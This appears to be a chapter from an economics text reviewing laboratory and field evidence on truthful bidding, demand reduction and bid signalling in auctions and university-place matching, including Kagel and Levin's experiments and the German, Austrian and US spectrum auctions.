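Like Kolumbus and Nisan's learning programs, people often fail to find a dominant strategy. In laboratory sealed second-price auctions, they regularly bid more than the item is worth to them. Several experiments have found more truthful bidding in formats where it is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, and where participants get more feedback. Spectrum auctions can't directly show whether companies bid truthfully, because outsiders don't know what a licence is worth to each company, but they do provide evidence of demand reduction and of companies using bids to communicate.

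Experimenters can measure truthful bidding because they set the bidders' values. A participant who wins a unit with an assigned value of $5 receives $5 minus the price.

### Demand reduction against computer rivals

*Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1999) tested whether people reduce demand when this is clearly the best strategy. Each participant bid for two identical units and valued both at the same random amount, up to $7.50. Participants knew that they faced three or five computer rivals, each bidding its true value for a single unit. The highest rejected bid set the price of both units. The best strategy was to bid full value for the first unit and 0 for the second, for the same reason as in Ausubel and colleagues' example with two bidders.

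Most of the 44 people who submitted sealed bids reduced their demand, but few reduced it fully. In the last 12 auctions, 61 per cent of bids for a second unit were more than 5 cents below value, compared with 12 per cent of bids for a first unit. Eight people came close to the best strategy, and 15 reduced their demand only partly. Six bid roughly their full value for both units, which cost them a third of the profit they could have expected.

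The other 15 repeatedly bid more than their value for the first unit, although the instructions warned against it. They lost about 12 cents per auction on average, while the best strategy would have earned them 74 cents. Overbidding is hard to unlearn because it often does no harm. Someone who values a unit at 5 and bids 6 still earns 1 if the price is 4. With three computer rivals, 56 per cent of the excessive bids for a first unit caused no loss.

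Another 30 people faced a rising price and saw each rival leave. Kagel and Levin explain why this makes the decision easier. Suppose values range from 0 to 100, the participant values each unit at 90, and only one rival remains after another leaves at 50. Giving up one unit ends the auction immediately with a profit of 40. Holding out for both until the price reaches 90 earns 40 on average if the last rival leaves first, and nothing otherwise. The participant can see that giving up one unit is better without calculating any probabilities.

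Participants won both units in 1.7 per cent of clock auctions, compared with 15.3 per cent of sealed-bid auctions. Their bids for a second unit affected the price 11 per cent of the time in clock auctions and 32 per cent of the time in sealed-bid auctions.

Kagel and Levin then tested why the clock helped. When it hid rivals' exits, people bid much as they did in the sealed auction. When the experimenters announced the second-highest rival value before a sealed auction, many people ignored it. More people used it after the experimenters displayed it in yellow below the bids and made participants write it down. Even so, when participants valued the units more than that rival did, they won both units 17 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent on the clock. The clock helped both because it provided the information and because people had to act on it repeatedly.

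A third group of 27 people used the same kind of clock but paid according to Ausubel's clinching rule, which removes the reason to reduce demand. Only 21 per cent of their bids for a second unit were more than 5 cents below value. The table shows how many people in each group came within 5 per cent of the highest profit they could have expected:

| Format | Best strategy for the second unit | Share of people close to the maximum profit |
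|---|---|---|
| One price, sealed bids | Bid 0 | 14 per cent |
| One price, clock with visible exits | Give it up before it affects the price | 47 per cent |
| Clinching, clock with visible exits | Bid its value | 85 per cent |

Kagel and Levin caution that people may do well under clinching simply because they are inclined to bid their values anyway. Clinching should raise more revenue than a single price in this setting, but in the experiment the sealed single-price auction raised more, because people overbid for the first unit and didn't reduce their demand enough for the second.

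### Clinching with visible and hidden exits

Computer rivals that always bid their values can't react to anyone. Kagel and Levin (2006) later had people bid against each other in an experiment reported in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*. They recruited 64 participants, mostly undergraduates, and put them in groups of four. Each person wanted up to two units, and two or three were for sale. All the formats charged VCG payments, but they differed in what bidders could see.

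In the sealed version, and in a clock version that revealed nothing until the end, truthful bidding was a dominant strategy. A second clock version showed every exit and announced each clinched unit immediately. As explained earlier, rivals can then react to one another, so truthful bidding is only an equilibrium. People nevertheless bid truthfully most often in this version:

| | Clock, exits visible | Clock, exits hidden | Sealed bids |
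|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding is | An equilibrium | Dominant | Dominant |
| Truthful bids, auctions 1–12 | 83% | 43% | 18% |
| Truthful bids, auctions 13–24 | 83% | 52% | 13% |
| Truthful bids, auctions 25–36 | 78% | 57% | 23% |
| Efficiency, auctions 1–12 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Efficiency, auctions 25–36 | 98.8% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

The figures for truthful bids cover each person's higher-valued unit only when they didn't win it, since a clock auction doesn't show how high a winner would have bid. A bid counted as truthful if it was within about 13 cents of the value, or at the clock step just above or below it. Efficiency is the total value achieved as a share of the maximum. The differences in efficiency look small partly because efficiency would have been about 92 per cent even if everyone had chosen bids at random between 0 and their values.

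People made different mistakes in the two formats with a dominant strategy. In the sealed-bid auction, they mostly bid too much, which raised the seller's revenue in the first 12 auctions by 86 cents per auction compared with truthful bidding. In the clock auction with hidden exits, they mostly left too early at first, which lowered revenue by 83 cents.

The wording of the instructions seems to explain this difference. In an earlier experiment, Kagel, Levin and Scott Kinross described the same rules in two ways to people bidding against computers in the clock auction with hidden exits. When the instructions used the language of sealed bids, 47 per cent of bids were too high and 17 per cent too low. When they described units as "clinched", 19 per cent were too high and 34 per cent too low. The possible strategies and payments were identical, so in game theory the wording should have made no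 difference.

Kagel and Levin believe that visible clinching helps because it happens while people are still bidding. Once the price rises above a bidder's value for a unit they haven't won, they can see that they would lose money by winning it. In a sealed-bid auction, the same bidder might win with a bid above their value, pay a low price and conclude that the bid was a good one.

An experiment tested this idea with 13 people in clock auctions for one item. The screen didn't show how many rivals remained, but each auction stopped as soon as only one bidder was left. Participants who were still bidding above their value therefore knew that winning would mean a loss. Some people overbid at first, but almost nobody did in the last 15 auctions. In the standard version, where bidders see each exit, people learn to bid truthfully almost immediately. Seeing exits therefore seems to speed up learning,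 but people can learn without it.

The comparison of formats has a statistical weakness. All the data for the clock with visible exits come from one session of 16 people, of whom only eight stayed for the last 12 auctions. Kagel and Levin treat each person as an independent observation, although participants in the same session influence each other. They defend this by pointing to similar results with computer rivals, where this problem doesn't arise.

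Other experiments had partly similar results. In *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Engelmann and Grimm (2004) compared five formats with two bidders and two units, and also found that visible clinching worked better than sealed bids. Manelli, Sefton and Wilner found more truthful bidding with visible clinching but no difference in efficiency. Kagel and Levin suggest that Manelli, Sefton and Wilner ran too few auctions, or used too few possible values, for mistakes to change who won.

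### Clock and sealed auctions for one item

Li tested whether people follow a dominant strategy more often when it is also obviously dominant, by comparing formats that all had a dominant strategy. The experiment had 144 participants in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions and the other half played ten clock auctions, for a prize worth between $10 and $130 to each bidder.

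Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant with a random surcharge of up to $3, which bidders learned only afterwards. In the sealed variant, the highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest bid by more than the surcharge, and paid the second-highest bid plus the surcharge. In the clock variant, the price kept rising by that amount after the second-to-last bidder left. Truthful bidding was still a dominant strategy in both, and an obviously dominant one with the clock. The table gives the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value:

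| | Sealed, rounds 1–5 | Clock, rounds 1–5 | Sealed, rounds 6–10 | Clock, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 8.04 | 3.19 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| With random surcharge | 3.99 | 1.83 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

If everyone bid truthfully, the winner of a standard auction would earn about $4 on average, so the typical error in the sealed auction was larger than the winner's expected profit.

Li found a similar difference in an experiment without bidding. Four people divided four money prizes, whose values they all knew, in an order set by priority numbers. In one version, each person submitted a ranking, and a computer gave each in turn the highest-ranked remaining prize on their list. In the other, people took turns picking a prize. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy, yet 36 per cent of the ranking games ended with the wrong allocation, compared with 7 per cent when people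 picked directly. The most common mistake in the rankings was to put the second-best prize first.

The prizes were small, at most $1.25, so Li ran the game once with 404 new participants and prizes of up to $15. Even with the larger prizes, the error rates were 40 and 8 per cent. However, $15 is still far less than a company risks in a spectrum auction.

Li's clock differs from the sealed auction in several ways at once. Bidders watch a price rise, make their decisions as it rises, and see how many rivals remain. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features by repeating Li's auctions in Berlin and adding formats in between, with 66 to 72 people in each. They measured how much of the clock's improvement over sealed bids each step produced, leaving out the first three auctions:

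| Format | Share of the clock's full improvement |
|---|---|
| Sealed bids | 0 |
| Sealed bids, after which people watch a clock determine the outcome | About 50 per cent |
| Live bidding on a clock with exits hidden | About 60 per cent |
| Live bidding on a clock with exits visible | 100 per cent |

Obvious dominance distinguishes the second format from the third, but the improvement in bidding between them was too small to rule out chance. Almost 40 per cent of the total improvement came between the third and fourth formats, which obvious dominance doesn't distinguish. In the last format, bidders learned most when they saw a rival leave at a price near their own value.

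Obvious dominance did better at predicting how people bid the first time. In the first auction, the average error was 6 to 10 euros with live bidding and 12 to 15 euros with sealed bids. But people who had submitted sealed bids and then watched the clock once were at least as accurate in their second auction as live bidders were in their first. In the unfamiliar auctions with a surcharge, live bidding gave no advantage even in the first auction. A live clock might therefore help someone who bids only once, but a practice round that displays a clock could perhaps help about as much.

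### Assigning university places in rounds

Experiments on matching also compare dominant strategies with equilibria. In deferred acceptance, a standard method of assigning students to universities, students apply to their first choices. Each university provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices, until nobody is rejected. Normally students submit a ranked list and a computer carries out these steps, which makes an honest list a dominant strategy.

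*Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020) tested a version of deferred acceptance in which students carry out the steps themselves, applying to one university at a time and learning whether it rejects them. Applying to the best available university in each round is the matching equivalent of straightforward bidding. It is an equilibrium if everyone does it, but it isn't a dominant strategy, because one student's application can affect where others apply later, and their reactions might hurt that student.

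The experiment had 288 participants, 96 in each format. Groups of eight competed for eight places over 20 rounds, with new preferences and exam grades each round. A first choice paid 22 euros and a last choice paid 1 euro, but participants were paid for only one randomly chosen round. In one of the iterative formats, participants also saw the lowest grade each university was currently accepting.

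| | Ranked list | In rounds | In rounds, with cutoff grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is | Dominant | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Honest play, all rounds | 48% | 64% | 70% |
| Honest play, last ten rounds | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| Stable assignments, last ten rounds | 48% | 68% | 77% |

An assignment is stable if no student would rather have a place that stayed empty or went to someone with lower priority. Stability is a more reliable basis than honesty for comparing the two formats, because it depends only on who ends up where. Honesty is not quite comparable between them, since a ranked list contains choices that a student who applies in rounds might never have to make.

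In all three formats, the typical mistake was to skip universities that seemed out of reach. Students who submit a ranked list don't find out whether they predicted their chances correctly, but those who apply in rounds and are rejected by a supposedly safe university learn at once that their predictions are unreliable. Bó and Hakimov found that students rejected in this way were more likely to stop skipping universities. They suggest that a clock auction gives overbidders similar feedback, since an overbidder can see that rivals are still bidding at prices above the overbidder's value.

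Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019), in *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*, found a weaker effect. When students applied in rounds, they followed their true preferences only slightly more often than when they submitted a ranked list. The improvement was clearer in a version where schools made offers and students responded. Klijn and colleagues conclude that the dynamic formats do better on stability and average payoffs, but Bó and Hakimov point out that the difference in stability wasn't statistically significant when students made the applications.

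Bó and Hakimov attribute the different results mainly to market size. The other experiment had four students and four schools, so the lists were short and participants got little feedback in each round. In an earlier experiment that Bó and Hakimov cite, 75 per cent of participants eventually submitted honest lists when they had four schools to rank, but 45 per cent did so with six. Participants in the smaller experiment also knew everyone's priorities, whereas Bó and Hakimov's students didn't know each other's grades. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

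### Dominance without much effect on behaviour

The formats that worked best gave people both more feedback and a weaker guarantee. The feedback is the more plausible cause, so these results don't imply that people prefer weaker guarantees. Comparing formats that give participants no feedback while they choose can help separate the two effects.

In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) compared standard deferred acceptance with two mechanisms that participants can profitably manipulate. One lets students waive priorities that don't affect their own assignment, and the other is designed to give students places as high on their lists as possible overall. People frequently misreported in all three, and the rates of honesty did not differ significantly. An earlier experiment found more honesty when students could waive priorities than under the standard version.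 Participants don't seem to respond much to a dominant strategy they don't recognize.

A common objection to laboratory research is that students may not behave like the people who really make these decisions. Freer and colleagues also tested parents, who misreported about as often as students did, although students made more obvious errors. People make mistakes even when the decision is important. Li cites field studies in which real applicants, including doctors applying for hospital training, misreported their preferences despite having a dominant strategy.

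More transparency can also make predictions worse. Nagel and Saitto point to the ultimatum game, where proposals fit the simple theoretical prediction much less well than in the dictator game. Keeping the money is a dominant strategy in the dictator game because the second person can't reject the split. The ultimatum game fails Nagel and Saitto's as-if dominance standard, whereas clinching and sequential versions of deferred acceptance meet it.

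The experiments with visible exits gave bidders few reasons to exploit the weaker guarantee. Kagel and Levin put participants in new groups after each auction, so nobody could build a reputation for punishing rivals. Bó and Hakimov kept groups together but changed participants' preferences each time and hid their identities. The experimenters also told participants their values, whereas a telecommunications company may spend months estimating what a licence is worth. These experiments therefore provide good evidence that feedback reduces mistakes, but much less evidence about what happens when a few experienced companies meet repeatedly and look for ways to influence each other.

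### Selling sports cards

In *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, List and Lucking-Reiley studied demand reduction outside the laboratory by selling nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. They randomly assigned people to an auction with a single price or one with VCG payments, and found that bidders reduced their demand under the single price.

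Random assignment should have made the two groups value the cards about equally on average, so the payment rule probably caused the difference in their bids. But the experimenters didn't know what the cards were worth to anyone, so they couldn't tell whether people bid truthfully under VCG payments. When David Porter and Roumen Vragov repeated the comparison in a laboratory with assigned values, people departed substantially from truthful bidding under both payment rules.

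### Dividing the spectrum in Germany and Austria

Governments don't assign companies to auction formats at random, and each spectrum auction has its own bidders, licences and economic conditions. Researchers usually have to infer bidders' strategies from their bids, but for the German auction of 1999 they also had a statement from one of the bidders.

Ten blocks of mobile spectrum were for sale, and only Mannesmann and T-Mobil were serious contenders. Every new bid had to exceed the previous one by at least 10 per cent. Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising 18.18 million by 10 per cent gives almost exactly 20 million, which T-Mobil then bid on the first five blocks, leaving the other five to Mannesmann. The auction ended after two rounds, and each company got half of the spectrum at the same price.

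According to the economist Paul Klemperer, T-Mobil said afterwards that the companies had no agreement but that it had understood Mannesmann's first bid as an offer. This closely matches the theory of signalling in ascending auctions, because the opening bids signalled a way to divide the blocks and either company could have punished the other by competing for all ten. We can't tell from this episode how much revenue Germany lost, because that depends on how high each company would have bid.

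Large differences in revenue can also suggest demand reduction. Engelmann and Grimm point out that European auctions of third-generation mobile licences in 2000 raised 650 euros per inhabitant in the United Kingdom and 615 in Germany, but only 100 in Austria and 20 in Switzerland. Revenue differed between Germany and Austria even though they used similar rules and both auctions ended with six companies holding two blocks each. Before the Austrian auction, the largest company, Telekom Austria, said publicly that it would be satisfied with two of the 12 blocks, but would bid for a third if a rival did.

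The statement combined an offer with a threat, and the outcome fits it. But the German and Austrian auctions also differed in other ways. Germany had seven bidders, so at least one had to lose, while Austria had only six, who could each win two blocks. Austria's auction also took place about three months later, when investors were less enthusiastic about telecommunications. We therefore can't use the gap of 515 euros per person to estimate what demand reduction cost.

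### Early auctions in the United States

The first large American spectrum auction, in 1994, sold nationwide licences for paging services. Kagel and Levin note that bidders there appear to have valued additional licences less than their first, which is when demand reduction is profitable. The economist Peter Cramton reported that the largest bidder, PageNet, cut its request from three of the larger licences to two while it still valued a third at much more than the current price. PageNet worried that asking for the third would raise the price of the other two.

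PageNet's bids alone wouldn't have revealed this, because a company that stops asking for a third licence may be trying to hold down prices or may think the licence isn't worth a higher price. Distinguishing the two requires information about the company's values and reasoning.

Some signals are easier to detect. In an auction held in 1996 and 1997, US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, which covered Rochester, Minnesota. US West outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa, where it had previously shown no interest, with bids of $313,378 and $62,378. Most bids in the auction were in whole thousands of dollars, but the last three digits of these bids identified the licence that US West wanted McLeod to give up. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and won back the Iowa licences at higher prices, so US West paid nothing for its retaliatory bids.

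Cramton and Jesse Schwartz looked for such codes and for retaliatory bids throughout the auction. They found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used them, but these bidders won more than 40 per cent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. The codes are strong evidence of communication, since bidders normally bid in whole thousands and a bid would rarely end in a rival's licence number by accident. The lower prices are weaker evidence that signalling worked, because the companies that signalled may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they paid. The Federal Communications Commission later made bidders choose from a list of amounts, which prevented them from coding digits but not from retaliating with ordinary bids.

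Companies also make mistakes. When Kagel and Levin presented their findings about people who bid more than their values, someone closely familiar with the American spectrum auctions said the behavior reminded them of at least one bidder.

### Inconsistent bids in combinatorial clock auctions

Researchers can't compare a company's bids with its true values, but they can check whether the bids are consistent with each other. Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff did this for combinatorial clock auctions and found inconsistent bidding. A company that bids straightforwardly according to a fixed valuation would pass the revealed-preference test described earlier, so the inconsistent bidders must have deviated from straightforward bidding, lacked a fixed valuation, or both.

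A company's bids can be inconsistent for several reasons, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which one applies. The company might ask for more spectrum than it wants during the clock stage to preserve its right to bid later. It might also reach a budget limit, or revise its estimate of what the spectrum is worth after seeing how much its rivals want. With thousands of possible packages, it may not have worked out the value of each one, or may have bid on only a few that its managers had approved.

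Nor do consistent bids prove that a company is honest, because demand reduction can pass the same test.
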